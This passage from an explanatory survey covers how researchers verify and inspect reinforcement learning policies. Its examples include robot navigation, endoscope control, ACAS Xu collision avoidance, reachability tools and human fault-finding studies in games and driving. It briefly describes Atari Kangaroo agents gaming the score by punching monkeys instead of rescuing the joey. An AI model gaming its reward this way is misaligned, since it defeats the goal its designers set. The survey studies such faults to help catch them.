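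A programmer could also enforce such rules with a filter that reads the 16 values and blocks "up" when the upper edge is bright. Like the shield for sepsis dosing, the filter would have to choose a replacement action, and the policy might perform badly in the situations that follow. Selecting a policy that already satisfies the rules avoids this problem but requires training many policies that are then rejected.

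### A counterexample beside a harmless input

Corsi and colleagues show two inputs for one of the PPO policies, both with a bright upper edge. The inputs differ only by 0.18 in the sixth value, which belongs to a square in the second row. The policy acts safely on one input but steers up towards the wall on the other.

The paper calls this change insignificant, but an observer could probably see it, because brightness changes by an average of nearly a fifth of the full range over a sixteenth of the image. The observer would have no reason to think it mattered, though, because the wall is equally close along the upper edge in both images.

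### Driving a robot without a map

Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, all of whom also worked on Amir and colleagues' study, looked at the Turtlebot's wasteful behaviour instead of its collisions in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (2022). Policies trained with PPO often turned back and forth on the spot, turned by more than 180 degrees when turning the other way would have been shorter, or turned away from a target that lay straight ahead with a clear path. For each habit, the team wrote a short program that recognizes when the robot is about to do it. During training, each violation added to a cost that the algorithm tried to keep below a limit.

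In simulation, the baseline policies turned back and forth about 13 times per run, while the policies trained with the added rules almost never did. Their success rate was also higher, at about 95 per cent compared with 87.

Corsi and colleagues then selected 60 networks of each kind, all with a success rate of at least 85 per cent, and checked them with Marabou. Each check could take up to 36 hours and use 6 GB of memory.

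| Behaviour to avoid | Training | Violation found | Proved absent | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning back and forth | baseline | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning back and forth | with added rules | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| Turning more than 180 degrees | baseline | 51 | 0 | 9 |
| Turning more than 180 degrees | with added rules | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| Turning away when the path is clear | baseline | 60 | 0 | 0 |
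| Turning away when the path is clear | with added rules | 9 | 34 | 17 |

The added rules clearly helped, but 22 of the networks can still turn back and forth, a behavior that had almost disappeared in simulation. Networks whose checks timed out may or may not break a rule, so between 9 and 26 of the networks trained with the rules can turn away from a clear path. The verifier can stop at the first counterexample but has to rule out every case to prove that a network follows a rule, so some of the undecided networks may well follow it but be too hard to prove.

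Only the last behaviour concerns a single decision. Turning back and forth takes two decisions, and turning by more than 180 degrees takes at least seven. A verifier can check such short sequences by linking several copies of the network, but each copy adds 64 hidden units. Guaranteeing behaviour over a whole journey requires other methods.

Amir and colleagues' collision rules do concern single decisions, and checking them revealed even more violations. The team trained 780 policies, each with a success rate of at least 96 per cent, and checked them against three rules, which covered obstacles straight ahead, slightly to the left and slightly to the right. Of these policies, 752 broke at least one rule. Most of the checks took only seconds.

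Some of the 28 policies that passed might still drive into the obstacle. Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if the score for "forward" exceeded the others by a margin, which they set separately for each training algorithm. A policy that prefers "forward" by less than this margin would therefore pass. To rule out such cases, they would have to repeat the check with a margin of zero.

### Would a reviewer have found these inputs?

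Reading the network would not have helped, even though Amir and colleagues' networks have only 483 weights and other constants. Katz and colleagues consider it impossible to reason about large networks by hand.

Watching runs would have revealed some faults. A habit that occurs 13 times per run is obvious, and the team behind the added rules noticed the three wasteful behaviours by studying trained robots. In the colonoscopy study, Corsi and colleagues marked where one PPO policy broke the rules in a simulated colon, and many of the marks are at sharp bends. A doctor watching the endoscope take those bends might have objected. Faults that remain after a policy has been trained to follow a rule are harder to see, because the policy no longer breaks the rule in the situations it usually encounters.

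A reviewer could also test a policy on made-up inputs. The chance of finding a violation then depends on the share of the region where the policy breaks the rule. If that share is 1 per cent, 20 random inputs will all miss it about 82 per cent of the time. The counts of failing policies do not show this share, since a policy fails if it breaks the rule on even one input.

Some methods estimate what share of inputs is unsafe, or map the unsafe inputs. In a comparison reported by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network. Three approximate methods found about 90 per cent of the unsafe region in 13 seconds or less. A reviewer could use such a map to decide whether a fault is rare or a serious gap in what the policy has learned.

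Even an automated search for bad inputs misses many faults. Amir and colleagues compared Marabou with a gradient attack, which starts from an arbitrary input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most increases the score of the forbidden action. The attack found 1,421 violations of the collision rules, and Marabou found 2,126. A person can easily judge an input found by either method, for example one where the robot moves forward although an obstacle is straight ahead and the way to the side is free.

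### Could these inputs occur in use?

A verifier treats every combination of values in the region as possible. This is fairly reasonable for the robot, because nearly any set of distances corresponds to some possible arrangement of obstacles. Amir and colleagues also confirmed on a physical Turtlebot that policies with violations collide or get stuck in loops.

The colonoscopy regions are more doubtful. Neighbouring parts of a real image usually have similar brightness, but the verifier may combine a bright upper edge with a chequered pattern that no colon would produce. The marks at sharp bends show that at least one PPO policy breaks the rules on images from the simulator, but some of the other policies might fail only on impossible images.

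Like the impossible runs in Jin and colleagues' models, impossible images can cause false alarms but do not weaken proofs, including those for the three L-PPO policies. A false alarm may lead a developer to reject a good policy or spend time repairing a fault that could never matter.

One remedy is to restrict the search to realistic inputs. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) does this for networks that recognize handwritten digits, using a second network trained to reproduce typical images. The counterexamples it found this way looked like digits, whereas those found without the restriction were often random noise. *VeriFlow* (2024) uses a model of how likely each input is and searches only among the more likely ones.

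The proof then also depends on the second model. If that model learned from images of healthy colons, it might exclude bleeding or a large polyp as unlikely, and the verifier would skip situations where a mistake is especially dangerous. It seems safer to search the full region first, then use the model of realistic inputs to sort the counterexamples.

Policies with memory have a related problem, because a verifier that allows any memory state may report a violation that no actual history could produce. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that considers only states the policy can reach and estimates what share of them lead to a violation. In a task where several agents cooperate, the estimates were about 1.2 per cent on a 10-by-10 grid and 1.7 per cent on a 20-by-20 grid. The method takes milliseconds,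 but its results are statistical estimates, not proofs.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The policies in these studies are small by current standards. Every year, developers enter their verifiers in a competition that gives each tool a series of networks and rules to check, with limited time for each. In 2025, eight teams entered and the main track had 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, there were 13 tools and 24 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

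α,β-CROWN won in both years. It computes bounds on graphics processors and splits units where the bounds are too coarse. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94 per cent), with an average time limit of about 141 seconds. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Some checks on that network allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units settled. Much smaller image classifiers can be harder to check. In a test of six of them, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each, and on one network it failed to finish 14 per cent. Marzari and colleagues also name transformers, the type of network behind language models, as an open problem for policy verification. The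 competition includes two transformers that classify images, but they have at most three layers and 76,000 parameters.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and Vibecheck had none. Rounding causes some disagreements between tools. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the specified region, so one tool could prove a rule, another could refute it, and both could be marked correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the region.

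A developer can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. A verdict that no counterexample exists is harder to confirm, because most tools don't produce evidence that others can check. The organizers hope to eventually require a proof with every such verdict. Until then, a hospital that wants to rely on one of the three L-PPO policies could at least repeat the check with a verifier that works differently.

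## Aircraft collision avoidance: from single decisions to whole encounters

The proofs for the three L-PPO endoscope policies cover single decisions but not where a series of them leads. For ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, researchers have checked the same neural networks both one decision at a time and over whole encounters. The networks passed most of the single-decision checks, but they can still steer a drone into a collision.

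### A table compressed into networks

ACAS Xu advises a drone whether to turn when another aircraft (the intruder) comes within 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km). Its designers modelled such encounters as an MDP and solved it by dynamic programming, which works out the best action in every state from the model's known probabilities. This produced a table with a score for each action in each state.

A state consists of the distance to the intruder, its direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right, and "clear of conflict", which requires no turn.

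In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain that the table had to shrink because it was too large for certified aircraft computers. The original needed hundreds of gigabytes, and even a thinned-out version with 600 million scores needed over 2 GB. Decision trees of up to 100 MB chose a different action from the table in more than 6 per cent of states. A neural network trained to reproduce the scores needed only 2.4 MB.

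Small errors in the scores can change the advisory, because the best and second-best actions often score almost the same. When trained with an ordinary measure of error, the network reproduced only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories. Julian and colleagues therefore penalized errors more heavily if they made the best action look worse or another action look better, which raised the figure to between 90 and 94 per cent.

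These networks score every action, as networks trained by Q-learning do, and a verifier can treat both kinds in the same way. They are not strictly reinforcement learning policies, however, because no agent learned the scores by trial and reward.

### Ten rules for single decisions

A later version has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 hidden units. Katz and colleagues used the solver-based search described in the previous section to check them against ten rules.

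| Rule | Networks checked | Proved | Violated | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: do not advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower intruder straight ahead and moving away: do not advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
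| Nearby intruder approaching from the left: advise "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearby intruder, previous advisory "weak right": advise "strong left" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant intruder: advise "clear of conflict" (two similar rules) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": advise "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

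The 35 violations of the second rule came from a problem with the rule. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The team decided that this was acceptable, a judgement a verifier could not have made. The violation in the last row was a real fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network.

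The 42 proofs for an approaching intruder do little to help prevent collisions. The rule covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At those speeds the aircraft meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves the drone sideways by only about 20 feet. If they are at the same altitude, any advice from the network comes too late to prevent a collision.

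### Collisions found by working backwards

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the networks prevent near collisions, which they define as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Their assumptions favour the system: both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors make no errors, and the drone follows each advisory exactly and immediately.

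The possible encounters are too varied to follow one by one from the start, so Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all near collisions into small groups by position, speed, heading and last advisory. The full range of speeds gave 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round these earlier states to points on a grid and run the network on each. Keep the states in which it gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
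4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in this group. If the aircraft are now more than 60,760 feet apart, the method has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision.

Because of the rounding, this procedure checks a slightly different system from the original, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks and no rounding. The first real near collision usually appeared in under a minute.

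| Drone's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The drone starts turning as soon as the intruder is in range, but is too slow to get away |
| 114 | 1,100 | The drone has already left the intruder's path and turns back into it |
| 964 | 1,198 | The drone keeps turning right as the aircraft approach the same altitude |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory changes from "weak left" to "strong right" late in a 159-second encounter |

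The second case is the most troubling. From the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran give, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the drone had flown straight. Instead, the system commanded a right turn that lasted nearly a minute and brought them within 254 feet. None of the ten rules applies at any point in this encounter, so even a network that satisfied all of them could behave this way.

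In the fourth case, the advisory changes as the intruder passes directly behind the drone. The number that encodes the intruder's direction then jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although both values mean "behind". Bak and Tran suspect that this jump leads to the collision. An engineer who knew how the inputs encode direction could have guessed that the jump might cause problems, but would still have had to find an encounter where it did.

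An intruder at 1,100 feet per second is flying at about the speed of sound, so the first two cases are extreme, although they are within the range the system was designed for. The fourth case involves ordinary speeds. All four cases come from an early prototype, and later versions may not have the same faults.

### Why simulation had not settled the question

Julian and colleagues had simulated millions of encounters and found that the compressed system performed better than the table on most measures. This is consistent with the collisions above, because a common measure compares the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system that prevents many near collisions can score well even if it causes a few new ones.

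Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random encounters at equal altitude under their own assumptions. About one in 88,000 ended in a near collision. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the rate fell to roughly one in 21 million. The drone flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of the equal-altitude near collisions, whereas the backward search found a near collision with the drone flying at 882 feet per second.

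The backward search can also prove safety. When Bak and Tran considered only drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the search examined 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no collision. The proof covers only the system with rounding, so an operator would have to install the same rounding step in front of the networks. The search also checks distances only once per second. Two aircraft approaching each other head-on at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to cover the time in between.

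### Reachability analysis and false alarms

Most reachability tools work forwards:

1. Enclose all possible starting states in a set with a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Push the set through the network to obtain a set containing every action the policy might choose.
3. Push both sets through the equations of motion to obtain a set containing every possible next state.
4. Compare this set with the unsafe region. If they overlap, stop.
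5. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 until the time limit.

As with Jin and colleagues' models, an overlap may be a false alarm, because the sets can contain states that the system never reaches (over-approximation).

Suppose an aircraft is up to 1 km off course on either side, and a policy corrects half of the deviation each minute. If the deviation is d, the next one is d − d/2, so the true range halves every minute. A simple tool computes the range of d (−1 to 1) and the range of the correction (−0.5 to 0.5) separately, then adds them to get −1.5 to 1.5. This range is too wide because it includes cases that never happen, such as an aircraft that is 1 km too far right and corrects to the right.

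| Minute | True deviation (km) | Calculated deviation (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.25 to 0.25 | −2.25 to 2.25 |
| 3 | −0.125 to 0.125 | −3.375 to 3.375 |

If forbidden airspace begins 3 km off course, the tool raises an alarm in the third minute, even though the aircraft is then within 125 metres of its course. Dividing the starting range into ten equal parts only postpones the alarm to the ninth minute.

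It is better to record how the quantities depend on each other. A zonotope is a shape that does this by representing each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. If the deviation is u, an unknown number between −1 and 1, and the correction is −0.5u, then the next deviation is 0.5u and its calculated range, −0.5 to 0.5, is exact. Networks also contain ReLUs, which bend straight lines, so the zonotope has to grow a little to enclose each bend. Over many steps, this growth can still cause false alarms.

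### Training policies that are easier to verify

The sets also grow quickly if small changes in the policy's input cause large changes in its action. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained policies to keep the sets small. At each training step, they fed the network a zonotope containing every slightly disturbed version of an observation. They trained the centre of the resulting set of actions for high reward as usual, and penalised the set's width so that the network learned to act similarly on all the disturbed versions.

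On tasks such as controlling a quadrotor's altitude and steering around an obstacle, these policies remained verifiable under input disturbances up to nine times larger than was possible for policies trained by other methods. They were also easier to verify with tools that do not use zonotopes. The times below are for the obstacle task.

| Verification tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
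|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 seconds | 2 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 seconds | 21 seconds |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 4 seconds |
| NNV | not verified | 1,903 seconds |

Training against individual bad inputs is a common way to make policies robust. It helped against the kind of attack used in training, but the guaranteed worst-case performance was no better than with standard training.

The main drawback is that the policies can be more cautious. One version of the quadrotor policy climbs more slowly and reaches its target later. Wendl and colleagues also stress that the training guarantees nothing, so each policy still needs verification. Existing tools cannot provide proofs for the more complex simulated robots common in reinforcement learning research, so the team could only show that the policies for these robots withstood attacks better.

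### Bounding the risk of policies that choose at random

Storm could calculate an exact probability for the platelet policy because the stock came in whole units. When the state varies continuously and the policy chooses actions at random, the action probabilities can differ at each of infinitely many states. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) instead calculate an upper bound on the failure probability.

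They divide the states into regions and use a solver to find the lowest and highest probability with which the policy chooses each action anywhere in a region. If the range is too wide, they split the region. This produces an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The model checker PRISM then uses the worst value in every range to compute the highest possible probability of failure within a fixed number of steps.

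For example, suppose a policy brakes with a probability between 0.90 and 0.98 throughout a region, and failing to brake twice in a row causes a crash. The upper bound on the crash probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, even if the true probability is as low as 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Smaller regions would narrow the range and lower the bound.

| Task | Steps | Upper bound on failure probability |
|---|---|---|
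| Keep a ball bouncing, narrow range of starts | 20 | 0 |
| Keep a ball bouncing, wide range of starts | 20 | 0 to 0.63, depending on the settings |
| Follow a car without hitting it | 7 | 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the settings |
| Balance a pendulum | 6 | 0.057 |

The settings determine the shape of the regions, how finely the method splits them and whether it merges new regions into earlier ones. They don't affect the policy. For the wide range of starts, the method gave a bound of 0.63 with rectangular regions, but with eight-sided ones it proved that the ball never stops. A high bound is therefore weak evidence against a policy. The low bounds are valid but cover very short periods, generally the longest the method could handle in three hours.

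The car-following task shows why the short period matters. The lead car drives at 28 metres per second, and the follower may start only 3 metres behind it at 32 metres per second. The follower can slow by at most 1 metre per second each second, so even under full braking it would hit the lead car after about 0.84 seconds. The bound of 0.031 is possible only because the seven steps end before the crash.

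### Memory and questions without a deadline

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) studies policies with memory, such as recurrent neural networks, in environments described by piecewise-linear functions. It proves that checking specifications with a time limit is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always find the answer given enough time. Without a time limit, as in "the drone eventually lands", the problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer every case correctly, however long it runs.

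The proof in the appendix of *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* uses an environment that returns the network's output as its next input. A recurrent network in such a loop can simulate any computer program. An algorithm that could always determine whether the output will eventually exceed a given value could therefore determine whether any program will eventually stop, which has been known to be impossible since the 1930s. The proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision. A deployed network stores numbers with limited precision, so it has finitely many states, but usually far too many to check.

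Particular cases can still be answered even though the general problem is undecidable. A tool can refute an "eventually" property by finding a run that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal. It can prove an "always" property by finding an invariant, as in the proof for the delivery robot. Hosseini and colleagues proved in 5 to 12 seconds that one recurrent cart-pole policy stays within its limits forever, using an approximation of the physics. A second policy violated all the limits they tried, and two of the four checks on a third had not finished after 10,000 seconds.

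The printed cart-pole specification requires the pole's angle to stay below a maximum but sets no minimum, so a pole that fell to the other side would satisfy it. The missing minimum may be only a misprint.

### What counts as evidence in aviation

Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. Developers write requirements, trace the code to them, and verify the result through reviews, analyses and tests. Reviews are qualitative judgements by people, and for the most critical software, someone other than the author must do much of this checking. Under a supplement, DO-333, developers can replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis if they can justify that the method is sound. They must still run some tests on the type of computer used in the aircraft.

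Neural networks fit this scheme badly. Nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement. Testers also normally measure how much of the code their tests have run, but a few inputs run nearly all of a network's code, because every input passes through the same multiplications. Formal analysis could fill part of the gap, but the tools would have to be sound. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their program does not guarantee soundness, because it rounds numbers. Bak and Tran suggest that their rounding step could help with certification, since it makes a network of any size behave like a large lookup table.

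Rules for learned components are at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning in 2024 and opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The 2024 guidance covers supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers) and unsupervised learning, but leaves reinforcement learning for later. The ACAS Xu networks learned to imitate a table, which is supervised learning. A policy trained by reinforcement learning would fall outside that guidance, even if it gave the same advisories.

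## Games and simulated driving: how well people find faults in agents

Aviation authorities accept human review as part of the evidence for aircraft software, so it matters how many faults reviewers find. Researchers have measured this for learned policies, mostly in video games and simulated driving, by planting a fault and asking people to find it. Participants had to work out what was wrong with an agent or why a whole run had failed, whereas the physicians who judged sepsis recommendations saw one decision at a time.

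### An agent that cannot see its own ship

In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and hides behind barriers. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained a normal agent and a flawed one whose input left out the part of the screen with the ship. They wanted a fault that was hard to see. Two other faults were too obvious, because an agent that saw only half the screen played only in that half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of the game under the barriers. The agent that could not see its ship scored about as well as the normal one after 160 million game steps of training.

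Sixty people without expertise in machine learning played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent had a malfunction and which of four objects it could not see. After that, they studied ten screens from each agent's game. Each screen appeared beside a counterfactual image, a changed version of the screen for which the agent would choose a different action. A third image highlighted the differences between the two. Finally, participants saw a tally of their own notes and answered the two questions again.

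Half the participants saw counterfactual images generated by a neural network. The method starts from the agent's internal representation of the screen, searches for a nearby representation that leads to the other action, and generates a matching screen. The other half saw real screens, each the closest match among 25 million recorded ones in which the agent had acted differently.

| Participants' answer | Generated images: before | After | Recorded screens: before | After |
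|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the flawed agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Chose the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Could not tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The generated images raised the success rate from 57 to 90 per cent. With the recorded screens, it fell from 63 to 47 per cent, though this could be chance. In the flawed agent's generated images, the ship never moved, because its position had no effect on what the agent did. The recorded screens often differed from the originals in many ways at once, sometimes including the ship's position, which hid the fault. Olson and colleagues write at one point that both kinds of image helped significantly, but their figures for the recorded screens contradict this.

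Finding the flawed agent was easier than saying what was wrong with it. In the generated-image group, nobody correctly named the ship as the missing object after watching the videos, but 60 per cent did after studying the images.

The task was still easier than a real review. Participants knew that exactly one of the two agents was faulty, and they had only four objects to choose from. The researchers also used a stronger setting of the image generator for the flawed agent to make the changes visible. A reviewer who did not know which agent was flawed would have had no reason to do this.

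### Explaining why a run failed

A counterfactual image may show a situation that the agent could not have reached. After a crash, for example, it might show the car safely in the next lane, even though another vehicle was blocking that lane. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) therefore searches for changes to the agent's last few actions that would have prevented the failure. It favours small, recent changes that still work if the other cars behave differently. In a highway simulation, it found a way to avoid 89 per cent of 247 crashes.

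Sixty members of the public then studied ten crashes with explanations. One group saw which action to change and what the car should have done instead, and the other saw only which action to change. Both groups then diagnosed nine new crashes without explanations. The first group identified the action to change in 42.6 per cent of cases and the right correction in 17.0 per cent. The second group identified the action in 42.2 per cent and the correction in 18.5 per cent.

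The extra information therefore made no measurable difference to how well people diagnosed new crashes. Every participant received some kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) explained the same failures that participants had to diagnose in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. A world model is a network that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change after an action. The team added a reverse world model, which predicts the situation before an action from the action and its result. If a user expected the agent to act differently, the forward model predicts what the expected action would have led to, and the reverse model generates a situation in which the agent would have taken that action.

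Seventy people watched agents fail to make coffee, or make it inefficiently, in a small grid world with fictional recipes. The agents had trained in a world where nothing changed, and the researchers had then moved, blocked or removed one object. Participants chose the object from one list of four and what had happened to it from another, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of getting both right. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw what the agent had expected at each snapshot.

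| What the researchers changed | Correct with explanations | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The explanations helped in every case. The hardest case was an agent that depended on something irrelevant to its task, which few people would think to check.

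The researchers helped participants by including a snapshot from the moment when the agent first went wrong. A reviewer with a long recording would have to find that moment themselves. The agents were also deliberately brittle, and a better-trained agent might fail in less obvious ways.

### Searching recordings with formal queries

In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023) let some participants choose what to watch. Thirteen graduate students studied a car that drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen. A second policy then took over and tried to hit other vehicles. The students knew about the bad behaviour but had to find the event that triggered it. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) give each student's results in a longer version of *ASQ-IT*.

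Five students used a policy summary, a fixed set of 40 short clips. An algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS selects moments when the agent's estimates for its best and worst actions differ most, much as VIPER weights states when it trains a decision tree. Because HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own estimates, it can miss a dangerous moment that the agent wrongly rates as harmless. The students complained that many clips showed the moments before a crash but not what caused it.

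The other eight used a query tool with drop-down menus. They described the first and last moments of a clip and could add a condition on what happened in between. For example, a student might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4 and is behind some car all the way. The tool translates this into a temporal-logic formula for finite recordings:

(lane_1 ∧ behind) ∧ X (behind U lane_4)

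Like a model checker, the tool turns the formula into a small automaton. It then uses the automaton to search a library of recorded runs, and shows up to four matching clips at a time.

Both groups first watched two clips of the faulty car and suggested possible triggers, then used their tool to check these ideas.

| | Query tool (8 students) | Highlights (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among first suggestions | 2 | 4 |
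| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

Three students in the highlights group abandoned the right answer for a vaguer one. They could not call up the clips they needed to test their ideas, and one said even 100 more videos of the same behaviour would not help.

The groups are too small to show that the query tool is better. If the same five students would have succeeded with either tool, at least four of them would have ended up in the larger group by chance about 32 per cent of the time.

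This tool lies between inspection and verification. As in model checking, the user states precisely what to look for and a computer searches for it. But it searches only recorded runs, and a person decides whether the behaviour in a clip is a fault. The user doesn't need a model of the environment or a finished specification, and can start with a vague suspicion and refine it after each set of clips.

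As with falsification, finding a match proves that the policy can behave that way in the simulator, but finding none does not prove that it never does. The query tool can miss behaviour that is in its library, because it skips clips outside a set range of lengths. Members of the public who tried it also wanted to ask about speed and distance, which its menus did not offer.

One student asked for clips that ended in a particular lane, hoping to see the car fail to get there. The tool returns only clips that match the query, so the car reached the lane in every one. To find failures, the student would have had to describe a failure, as people do when they write a specification.

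### Better answers or only more confidence?

The participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to whether they had helped.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Correct answers | Participants' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | before and after generated images | 57% → 90% | all found the explanations useful |
| Olson and colleagues | before and after recorded screens | 63% → 47% | all found the explanations useful |
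| Gajcin and Dusparic | with and without the alternative action | 42.6% and 42.2% | more confident with it; rated it more useful |
| Singh and colleagues | with and without expected situations | 65% and 27% | more satisfied and trusting with them; less mental effort |
| Amitai and colleagues | query tool and highlights | 4 of 8 and 1 of 5 | more satisfied with the query tool |

The generated images and the expected situations clearly improved accuracy. The alternative actions improved only people's confidence and their opinion of the explanations. Everyone who saw the recorded screens called them useful, but fewer people gave the right answer afterwards. So a company that chooses a review tool by asking reviewers whether it helped could choose one that makes them no better at finding faults.

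### A fault that nobody had specified

In all these experiments the researchers knew the fault in advance, so they could have written a specification that ruled it out. The case for inspection is strongest when nobody has thought of the fault. The best example is from the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found that agents that played it very well were tracking the wrong object (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024).

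They made this discovery with an agent designed to be readable:

1. A program lists the objects on the screen with their positions and other properties.
2. Simple formulas calculate relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these values.
4. VIPER turns the network into a decision tree.

In Pong, the tree compared the height of the agent's paddle with the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This puzzled the team until they looked at how the opponent moves. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay, so the two are at almost the same height (their correlation is 0.996). The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide to the ball's height than the ball itself.

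A fault in a tree may not exist in other policies, so Delfosse and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks that play from the screen image. When they made the opponent invisible but left it in the game, the networks' scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of the readable agents.

Nothing in earlier explanations had suggested this. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's choice, had marked the ball and both paddles. The maps looked reassuring because a good player would watch all three, but they did not show how the network used these objects.

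The readable design also made the repair simple. The team removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent. The new agent won by an average of 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against an invisible opponent.

Verification would probably not have revealed the fault. The original agent usually beats the programmed opponent, so a model checker would have computed a high probability of winning. Bastani and colleagues' proof for Pong could not have revealed the fault either, because they replaced the opponent with a wall.

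Now that the fault is known, someone could write an action rule against it. For instance, the agent must not move up when the ball is approaching well below its paddle. A verifier could check this rule for every position of the opponent. A rule that the opponent's position must never affect the action would be too strict, since a good player may aim away from the opponent.

Whether this counts as a fault depends on how people use the agent. Following the programmed opponent's paddle works very well, and this shortcut does harm only when the opponent changes.

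Watching an agent can also reveal a fault that nobody has specified. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb up and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so trained agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch them. Anyone who knows the aim of the game can see this problem. The Pong agent's fault is harder to see because the agent looks as if it is following the ball.

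### Testing the Pong result further

An agent might fail against an invisible opponent only because the screen looks unfamiliar. A fairer test keeps the opponent visible but stops it from moving while the ball travels towards the agent. This should make the game easier for an agent that tracks the ball. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 such alterations to 16 Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used a larger collection to test six kinds of neural-network agent.

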